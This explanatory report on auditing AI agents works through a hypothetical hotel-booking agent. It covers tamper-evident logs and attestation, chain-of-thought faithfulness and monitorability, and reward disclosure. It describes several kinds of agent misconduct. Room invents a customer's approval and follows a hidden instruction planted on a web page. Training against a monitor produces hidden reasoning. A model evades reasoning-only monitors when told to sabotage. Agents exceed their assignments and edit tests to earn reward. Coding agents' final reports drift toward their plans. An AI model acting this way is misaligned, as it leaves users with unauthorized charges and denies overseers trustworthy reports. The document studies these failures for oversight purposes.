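However, a company that controls the whole log can replace all three hashes with 215, 963 and 212, and the new chain will pass every check. The company could also drop the last entry, which would leave a valid chain of two. A digital signature does not prevent either change if the company holds the key, because it can sign the new version too. The owner of a log at the top of Nian and colleagues' scale may therefore still be able to rewrite it.

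The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outsider. On the day of the booking, Room's company sends the number of entries, 3, and the last hash, 852, to someone it does not control. The rebuilt chain ends in 212, so the outsider can tell that the log has changed. With SHA-256, the company could not feasibly construct a different history that ends in the same hash. The outsider does not need to see any of the traveller's data.

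*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logger for agents that uses such an outsider, called a witness. A witness run by the company would prove nothing to its customers. The logger's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund his work by offering a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but it holds regardless.

A published hash protects only the entries that existed when the company published it. If the company publishes one every midnight, it can rewrite the record of a morning booking any time before then. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a similar system that stores its hashes on a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers. When the blockchain is unreachable, the agent keeps acting, and the period in which someone could alter the log gets longer.

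### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, an auditor has to recompute the chain's hash for every later entry. In a log of a million entries, that is half a million hashes on average. Even if the company sends only a 32-byte hash of each later entry, the auditor receives 16 megabytes to check one entry. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, greatly reduces the amount of data the auditor needs.

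For a log with four entries, the company first computes a hash of each:

$$a=H(e_1),\quad b=H(e_2),\quad c=H(e_3),\quad d=H(e_4).$$

It then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, the root $R$:

$$p=H(a,b),\quad q=H(c,d),\quad R=H(p,q).$$

The company publishes only $R$. To prove later that $e_3$ was in the log, it gives the auditor $e_3$, $d$ and $p$. The auditor computes $c$ from $e_3$, then $q$ from $c$ and $d$, then the root from $p$ and $q$, and compares the result with the published $R$. The proof needs two hashes for four entries, and one more each time the log doubles. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or $20 \times 32 = 640$ bytes.

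Merkle trees were already an established way to protect fixed data written by a trusted author. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted them to a growing log whose keeper may be dishonest. In their system, the keeper must provide two kinds of proof on demand. A membership proof, like the one above, shows that an entry is in the log. An incremental proof shows that today's log still contains everything that an earlier root covered, so the keeper cannot return to an older version and continue from there undetected. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype proved membership with 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. It handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, enough for about 200 bookings a second with eight log entries each.

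Room's company could still keep two trees and show one to the traveller and the other to the hotel. Each tree would pass every test on its own. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the roots they have received, or that the keeper publish a single root for everyone. They assume that at least one auditor is honest, and they stress that tampering will go undetected unless someone examines the log.

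Crosby and Wallach's tree also makes it easier to delete private messages sooner than records of prices and approvals. The tree can store a label for each entry, so the company can delete entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. In a simple hash chain, an auditor cannot tell a deletion that follows the rule from one that hides a mistake.

### Attestation and TRACE

Published hashes make later changes detectable, but they provide no information about the software that wrote the entries. Room's company might have replaced its logger with a version that leaves out refused orders. Attestation addresses this problem with the help of a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor that hides a program's data even from the machine's operator. It works roughly as follows:

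1. When the logger starts, the processor computes a hash of the loaded software, known as the measurement.
2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker vouches for.
3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a published version of the logger.

*Agent Flight Recorder* explains that an outsider can check whether the measurement belongs to a known program, instead of trusting the company not to have switched off its logging. If the measurement matches the published version's, then the published version is what started.

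TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for records of this kind. The software company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. A TRACE record combines facts about an agent's software, rules and tool use in one signed file. The main parts below come from the sample record on PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the software's download page.

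| Part of the record | Contents | What an investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Evidence from the developer's servers, if the model runs there |
| Runtime | Type of chip and measurement of the software | A published version to compare it with |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and whether the software enforced them | The text of the rules |
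| Tool transcript | A hash and the number of tool calls | The calls themselves |
| Appraisal | The result of the verifier's check | A reason to trust the verifier |

In the hotel case, the record would show that Room made four tool calls, but not that one of them cost 900 euros, because the record contains only a hash of the transcript. If Room's company later produced a transcript, an investigator could use the hash to check that it was the original. The hash would be of little use if the company claimed to have lost the transcript.

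#### Whom one must then trust

An investigator with a TRACE record relies less on Room's company and more on other parties and components. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, lists what must be trusted: AMD, its firmware, the cryptographic methods and whoever physically hosts the machine. It also notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. A flaw in the published logger would therefore affect every log it wrote.

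The physical host is the weakest point in a dispute like this one. TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in 2025, uses a small device placed between a memory chip and its motherboard slot. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections of all three chip makers, though the attacker must also have taken over the core of the operating system. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that the device costs about 1,000 dollars and that the attack can extract attestation keys. Someone with such a key could sign a measurement for software that never ran.

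*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to the way current processors encrypt memory and considers it unrealistic to wait for better hardware. It adds that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. The value of an attestation therefore depends on where the agent runs. If Room's company rents its machines from a large cloud provider, it cannot easily open them, and the attestation is fairly good evidence even if the company is dishonest. If the company owns the servers, it has the physical access that the attack requires and probably controls the operating system too.

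According to MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, attestation at launch is well established, but continuous attestation of running software is still largely undefined. If someone altered the logger's behaviour an hour after it started, the original measurement might remain valid.

#### Who benefits

Four of the five organisations behind TRACE sell products that rely on attestation. OPAQUE (2026) sells a platform that produces signed records of agents' actions. AMD and Intel sell the processors, and Microsoft sells protected computing for AI on its Azure cloud. The fifth, the Technology Innovation Institute, is a research body under Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council and contributes cryptography meant to withstand future quantum computers.

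Claims about TRACE therefore need careful reading. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that with general adoption "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did." The project's documentation is more modest. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that TRACE does not record a model's chain of thought or protect the hardware against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory traffic. A valid record also does not show that a decision was correct, safe or lawful.

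It is too early to judge how widely companies will use TRACE. Version 0.1 is a developer preview that may change. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so this figure does not measure how many agents produce TRACE records.

### False entries and missing events

A hash chain preserves the false "sold out" entry just as it would a true one. Attestation does not help if the approved logger receives a false message from Room and records it correctly. TRACE's sample record, which is only an illustration, contains a harmless error of this kind. Its issue time is in June 2025, but it names a model version from October 2025 and a registry entry from June 2026. A signature on the record would be valid despite the wrong date.

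Some false entries begin as guesses. *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, an article by the developer of AgentTrace (an open-source recorder for coding agents), gives the example of a line that reads "Test suite passed". The recorder may have seen the test program finish successfully, copied the agent's own summary, or assumed success because the agent continued working. The developer wants recorders to label each fact as observed, inferred, missing and so on. If the software applied it correctly, such a label on "Approved" would at least distinguish the traveller's answer from assumed consent.

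A log can also miss events without any dishonesty. The AgentTrace article notes that a recorder may start after the session has begun, or may miss a second program running outside its view or a network request that takes another route. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could retrieve only some of the agents' logs, according to Kuan. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, every tool call is supposed to pass through a gateway that records it, but an action that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry. If an attacker takes over the whole machine, entries made after that cannot be trusted, even if the earlier ones are well protected.

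Zhao and colleagues point out that no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded. This matters most for claims about all of an agent's actions, such as "a person approves every booking". One proven exception refutes such a claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the log includes every booking, which an intact hash chain does not provide. An outside record can provide such evidence, but events missing from both records remain unknown.

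### Checking against outside records

Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for a record that the agent does not write and that no relevant action can bypass. They illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent e-mails documents. The firm's authorization server logs a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the e-mail at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15, with a hash of the attachment that the gateway computed itself. All three records show the same recipient and hash. To fake the approval convincingly, someone would have to falsify the logs of three separate systems.

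In the hotel case, the booking site's log is the natural one to compare with Room's. An investigator should check each log against the other, because a search that starts only from Room's entries would miss anything Room left out.

| Room's log | Booking site's log | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Order for room 7 at 900 euros | The same order | The order very probably took place |
| Request for the 120-euro room, "sold out" | No such request, and two such rooms still free | Room's entry is false, if the site's log is complete |
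| No second booking | A second booking with Room's signature | Room's log is incomplete |
| "Approved" | No information about how approval was given | The site cannot settle the question |

The second row depends on the booking site's log being complete. If the site lost an hour of data that morning, the missing request doesn't show that none was made. The last row has to be checked against a different source, such as the records of the service that issued Room's token, if that service also handled approvals.

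Two matching logs are not always independent sources. Suppose Room stated in a field of its order that the customer had agreed, and the booking site stored the order as it arrived. Both logs would contain an approval, but the site's entry would only be a copy of Room's statement. The price is better evidence because the site set it and charged the card. The bank's payment record would add a third source that neither Room nor the site controls.

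The traveller also has to obtain the site's record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service automatically sign a receipt for every request it receives from an agent. The service encrypts the receipt with a key from the agent's authorization token, so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log built on a Merkle tree. The traveller could then collect the booking site's receipt without asking either agent's company. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the response, so the traveller would still need a copy of the order from one of the parties, but nobody could substitute a different one.

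Figuera acknowledges the limits of this proposal. An action that never reaches a participating service produces no receipt. A service can collude with the company that runs the agent, and the traveller may not find every receipt. Most importantly, services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A booking site that often loses money in disputes over agents' purchases might want them, but one that earns a higher commission on a 900-euro room might prefer that the traveller have less evidence.

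Outside records also cover only an agent's dealings with others. If the price limit disappeared when Trip's software shortened a long conversation, no booking site or bank would have recorded that step. The message to Room would show that the limit was missing by then, but only Trip's own company would have a record of how it was lost.

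## Whether an agent's stated reasons explain its actions

Room's log may also contain a reasoning trace, the text that its model wrote while choosing a room. The trace may give the wrong reason for the 900-euro booking, even if a published hash proves that nobody has changed it since.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A reasoning trace is faithful if the reasons in it are the ones that produced the action. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the mechanisms the model used. A trace is monitorable if a person or another program can use it to predict what the agent will do or detect misbehaviour.

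A trace can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose Room wrote this before it booked:

> Room 7 has excellent reviews and a quiet location, so it suits this guest. The order needs the customer's approval. I have no answer yet, so I will mark it as approved.

Suppose also that the hotel's page contained a hidden instruction for agents to take room 7. Room's company runs the sub-agent 100 times on the original page and 100 times on a copy without the instruction. Room picks room 7 in 80 runs with the instruction and in 4 without it. The instruction must have caused most of those 80 choices, so a trace that mentions only the reviews and the location is probably unfaithful. A monitor could still have stopped the purchase, because the trace's last sentence shows that nobody had approved it.

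A trace can also contain no false reasons and still be useless to a monitor. If Room had written only "Room 7, then", nobody could have predicted the invented approval. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of monitorability, legibility and coverage. "Room 7, then" is legible because a reader can follow it, but it has almost no coverage because it leaves out nearly all the reasoning needed to reach the result.

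### The hint experiments

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons, so they usually change something in the input and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether a model that followed a hint mentioned it in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in this study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out a hint the model had used tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

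Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model gains a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. According to Young, when reinforcement learning made models rely more on the hints, the models still mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The models switched in 10,276 cases, and the judge found an acknowledgement in 70 per cent of those it could assess. The rate ranged across models from 40 to 90 per cent, with no clear relation to model size.

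| What the hint claims | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

The table leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the first position and rarely changed a model's choice. The models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, and least often acknowledged deferring to someone's opinion or to their own earlier answer. This is a concern for booking agents, which are commonly influenced by notes from earlier trips and other people's recommendations.

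The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75 per cent of influential hints in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests the figure was higher because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone can matter a lot. For one of the Qwen models, the main judge rated 68 per cent of the reasoning faithful, while a second method, which began with a keyword search, gave 99 per cent. Faithfulness scores are therefore of little use for choosing between agents unless the agents took the same test.

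Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answers. Mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 per cent of the traces and none of the answers. A traveller who reads only the agent's last message would miss most of these mentions.

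Hints also affect answers to medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), three commercial models followed wrong hints in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hints, and Claude did in about half of the cases. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time.

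*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests may confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model carries out many calculations in parallel, and any explanation in words must omit most of them. Room may have considered the reviews, the location and the hidden line, and written down only the first two. The paper also warns that developers might respond by training models to mention hints, which would improve test scores without making the stated reasoning reflect what decided the answer. The objection is fair as a point about measurement, but it helps the traveller less, because the omitted factor is the one that would show who was at fault.

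### The case for readable reasoning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports experiments suggesting that even unfaithful reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that need a lot of planning or memory, rather than treating it as the model's account of itself.

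*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for preserving readable reasoning. The paper has about forty authors, many from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They give two reasons why monitoring can work, which they call necessity and propensity.

Most language models consist of a fixed stack of layers, and information moves up through the stack each time the model writes a token. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the text. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out about 100 calculations in sequence if it answers immediately, or about 5,000 if it writes 50 tokens of reasoning first. So for a hard enough task, the model has to use the text as working memory. People can usually understand what it writes because it learned from human writing.

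Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, a tendency called propensity. Korbak and colleagues quote a model that explained a payment by writing "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A sentence like that from Room would have settled the question of the hidden line.

Korbak and colleagues expect a model's need to write out its reasoning to help with monitoring for the most severe risks, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, because these probably require long planning. A booking agent needs almost no planning to mark an unapproved order as approved. Monitoring it therefore depends mostly on the model's propensity to write out its reasoning even when it does not need to, which Korbak and colleagues do not consider robust. They also warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without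 writing anything down.

They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. They accept that a training method that greatly improved a model's behaviour could justify a small loss of monitorability.

### Why training on the reasoning can hide it

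Suppose a developer gives Room a reward of 1 for each completed booking. Room gets 0.7 on average if it waits for a real approval, because some travellers never answer, and always gets 1 if it invents one. The developer notices invented approvals in Room's reasoning and subtracts 0.6 from the reward whenever a monitor finds one there.

| What Room does | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
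|---|---|---|
| Waits for the traveller | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Invents an approval and writes this down | 1 | 0.4 |
| Invents an approval and writes "approved" | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, Room gains nothing by hiding what it does. The penalty makes waiting better than openly inventing an approval, so training may teach Room to wait. But if Room ever invents an approval without writing it down, it earns the full reward, and training will reinforce that instead. The monitor then reports fewer problems, although the travellers have as many as before. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), citing work by Baker and colleagues, reports that training against a monitor has produced reasoning that evades it.

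Developers can cause the same problem by accident. Korbak and colleagues point out that a penalty for long reasoning may remove steps that a monitor needs. Training the final answers to look good may also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. If human raters see the reasoning, their preferences can influence it too. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show reasoning to users, because users could report problems, but a company worried about embarrassing text might train the model to make its reasoning more presentable.

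### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning and is better able to control what it writes there.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performs a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced it. The score depends on how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. If the score is the product of these two rates, a monitor with rates of 80 and 90 per cent gets 0.72, and one that always reports the behaviour gets 0.

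| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower for most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower for most lengths of output |

Most of the decline occurred because Astra's reasoning was often short or nearly empty and left out the evidence that the monitor needed. In two tests the gap remained even when the reasoning was long, because Astra gave what looked like an independent justification for an answer that OpenAI's change to the input had influenced. Room's remark about reviews and a quiet location would be one such justification. In one of these two tests, on health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so reasoning and answers can change in opposite directions.

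OpenAI also tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. In one example, OpenAI told Astra not to think about a history question in its reasoning. Astra still answered correctly, but its written reasoning was about sunlight on a wooden desk and had nothing to do with how it reached the answer.

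When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a coding project and hide the sabotage, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that had access only to its reasoning. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk of evasion is largest for tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the decline in the table comes from tests without such an instruction.

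The cause is not clear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, so the penalty in the Room example may not be the cause. OpenAI also found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, as did its ability to solve tasks without writing out any reasoning.

Another concern is Astra's looped architecture. A looped model passes information through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more computation without producing text. With four passes, the 100-layer model above could carry out 400 calculations in sequence before writing a token. OpenAI is confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody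 could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called for an industry standard.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work, including that the model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, and suggests an indicator for each that developers could publish. Developers would choose their own methods of measurement, so they could adopt better ones as they appear. But the two very different results for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that figures from different companies might not be comparable.

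Astra's reasoning is still informative in some cases. The UK AI Security Institute placed the model in simulated cybersecurity tests where it could attack systems outside its assignment. In a group of runs where this was especially likely, Astra always considered the limits of the assignment in its reasoning but often went beyond them. A record of the actions alone would not have shown whether the model had overlooked the limits. The reasoning also showed that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so the institute does not know whether the model would act the same way outside one.

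### What users see

Most users never see the text these experiments examine. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what the large providers make available. Anthropic has a setting that returns the full reasoning to the software that called the model. OpenAI provides only summaries of its reasoning models' text, which it describes as a safety decision. Google displays the reasoning in its own development console, but other programs receive only a signed code. The company that builds a booking agent decides how much of what it receives to pass on to the traveller.

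Agents that control a web browser often show a list of actions. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, displays its plan, a description of each action, screenshots and a final summary. Users of coding agents usually rely on the agent's closing message about what it did.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven, or about six in a session with 65 tool calls, which is roughly the average. A model that read only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. The messages were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction. When an agent departed from its plan, its message became more likely to resemble the plan instead of the agent's actions.

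The low coverage is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers matched each statement to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" counts as covering one update, and any summary leaves some actions out. The drift towards the plan is more worrying. If Trip had planned to book a hotel for less than 350 euros, its last message might repeat that plan even though Room had paid 900. The study doesn't show how often agents make false statements like this. The researchers tried to measure it with a language model, but the model marked far more statements as true than a person did when checking the same logs, so they drew no conclusion.

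### Whether people notice errors

People can miss an agent's mistake even when the display contains the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

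In the second study, participants used three different summaries to judge finished tasks. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the participants' explanations are consistent with it. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

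In the third study, the full display included the checklist, with each item linked to the evidence for it. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. They also found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. These figures are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they are no evidence that the new display made people much better at judging answers.

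Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 online participants saw a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and a model's reasoning and verdict. The researchers had inserted errors into some of the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 69 per cent of the texts with a contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented fact, but in only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. Some of the reports in that last group were probably guesses, since participants also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the correct texts. People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the model and report fewer errors. A confident tone also made participants less likely to notice errors.

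Judging a moral situation is different from checking a hotel booking, where the traveller can compare prices. But in the hotel case, Trip leaves the price limit out of its message and Room leaves the hidden line out of its reasoning. A reader who does not already know about these omissions would see nothing wrong with either text.

#### Does more detail help?

People can find an error only if the display contains some trace of it, so showing only "Your flight and hotel are booked" is too little. Beyond that minimum, these studies do not support the idea that more detail improves understanding. Participants in the aquarium task could see every action and screenshot, and several described the display as long and repetitive.

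Better presentation can help people find an agent's errors. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about ten recorded sessions. They found errors more accurately and quickly with a visual display called VibeTrace than with the ordinary log of OpenCode, a coding agent. VibeTrace's developers ran this small test, and coding errors may be easier to display than a wrong assumption about aquarium prices.

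The traveller would probably learn more from the single line "Limit 600 euros, total 1,150 euros" than from the whole trace. But that line could be wrong if it came from the agent's own reasoning, as the checklist did in the third Magentic-UI study. When the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A booking service could avoid this by taking the limit from the traveller's original request and the total from the payment records, instead of asking the model whether it had stayed within budget.

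### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that its layers produce. These states could provide evidence about an agent's reasons that does not depend on what the agent writes. For example, researchers could record the states while Room reads many hotel pages, half of them with planted instructions, and look for a pattern $w$ that separates the two groups. If $h$ is the state just before a booking, a high value of $w\cdot h$ would suggest that the model had registered a planted instruction.

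This would not show that the instruction decided the booking, since Room might have registered it and ignored it. To test that, researchers can remove the pattern from the state,

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w,$$

and let the model continue. If Room now chooses a cheaper room, the pattern probably contributed to the original choice. Even this is uncertain, because the same pattern may also represent something else, such as urgent language in general.

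An investigator could apply such methods after the event if the deployer had saved the exact input, the developer had kept the same version of the model, and the investigator had access to the model's weights. Running the agent again may lead to a different booking, but feeding the recorded text through the same model reproduces its internal states almost exactly.

Interpretability has so far been little help with agents already in use. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it would need further breakthroughs to become a reliable, practical tool for overseeing agents, and *Beyond Training* still classifies monitoring internal states as research. OpenAI monitors Astra through the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. According to the system card, the company is investigating alternatives, including methods based on internal states, partly because the reasoning has become less informative.

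## What it means to disclose an agent's reward

Disclosing an agent's reward means giving outsiders the rule that scored the agent in training, in enough detail for them to work out which behaviour scored well. The reward used to train Room's model affects every booking Room makes, while a hidden line on a web page might explain only a single choice of room 7. If Room's developer had disclosed the reward, a regulator might have foreseen that Room would pay 900 euros without asking.

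### The formal setting

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) define this as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P_{sa}(s')$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. A state describes the current situation, such as "suitable room found, customer's limit unknown". If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the task moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{sa}(s')$, and the agent receives the reward $R(s,a,s')$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters.

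The discounted sum of the rewards is called the return. Since the same action can turn out well or badly, training aims for a high expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$, this is

$$V^\pi(s)=E[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots].$$

The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An optimal policy always picks the action with the highest value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

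Agents often cannot observe the whole state. Room cannot observe the traveller's price limit unless a message contains it or Room requests it. Language models fit this framework only approximately, as Gilbert and colleagues note.

### A booking agent that does not ask

Suppose a developer gives a booking agent a reward of 1 for a confirmed booking and subtracts 0.1 for each question to the user, because users dislike interruptions. Bookings succeed 90 per cent of the time if the agent asks nothing and 95 per cent of the time if it asks one question. With $\gamma=1$, booking without asking has an expected return of 0.90, and asking first has $0.95-0.10=0.85$. Training therefore favours not asking. It would favour asking only if the penalty were less than 0.05, the amount by which a question raises the success rate.

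Suppose also that the agent makes a purchase the user did not authorize in 10 per cent of cases when it does not ask first and in 1 per cent when it does. If the developer adds a penalty of 1 for each such purchase, the value of acting without asking becomes $0.90-0.10=0.80$ and the value of asking first becomes $0.85-0.01=0.84$, so training favours asking.

| Reward in training | Books without asking | Asks once first | Training favours |
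|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.90 | 0.85 | Not asking |
| Penalty of 1 for an unauthorized purchase | 0.80 | 0.84 | Asking |
| The same penalty, but the developer detects only half of these purchases | 0.850 | 0.845 | Not asking |
| The same penalty with full detection, but $\gamma=0.9$ and a question delays the booking by one step | 0.80 | 0.75 | Not asking |

The last three rows all fit the description "We reward completed bookings, discourage needless questions and penalize unauthorized purchases." A reader who has only this description can't tell whether the agent learned to ask. That depends on the size of the penalty, how the developer detects unauthorized purchases, and the discount factor. In the second row's setting, the penalty has to be above about 0.56 for the agent to learn to ask. The answer also depends on the success rates, which are facts about users and booking sites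 and not part of the reward.

### What the developer would have to disclose

A reward can come from a written formula, a model trained on human judgements, or an automatic check. Developers can combine these sources, and each requires a different kind of disclosure.

#### Written formulas

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* mentions rewards based on simple measurements, such as the time a user spends watching a video, and rewards that combine several, such as a self-driving car's lane position and fuel use. To disclose a combined reward, the developer would publish every term, its weight, the discount factor, and how it measures each quantity.

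MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, orders films by a formula that Gilbert and colleagues treat as a reward:

$$0.9\cdot\text{rank}(\hat r)+0.1\cdot\text{rank}(p).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the rating the site predicts the user will give, and $p$ is the number of ratings the film received in the past ten days. Each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. A film ranked 0.80 on predicted rating and 0.30 on popularity scores 0.75, and one ranked 0.78 and 0.90 scores 0.79, so the more popular film comes first although the user would probably like it slightly less. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the predicted rating is harder to explain because it comes from a trained model.

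#### Reward models

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers often train a reward model to imitate people's judgements. In a common method, people compare two answers, and training adjusts the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ so that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

matches their choices as closely as possible. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people would prefer answer A.

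A useful disclosure would include the instructions the raters received, who the raters were, a sample of their comparisons, and how often the model agrees with people on new comparisons. The instructions matter a great deal for a booking agent, because raters who see only the agent's last message may prefer "Your hotel is booked" to a question about the price, without learning what the room cost.

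#### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can decide whether the agent succeeded. A coding agent might receive a reward of 1 if its code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. The developer would have to disclose the checking program and everything the agent could change during the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test environment in which a model is supposed to solve an arithmetic puzzle by writing an expression in one file, but can also edit the file that contains the test. "Reward 1 if the test passes" describes this reward accurately, but omits that the easiest way to earn it is to edit the test.

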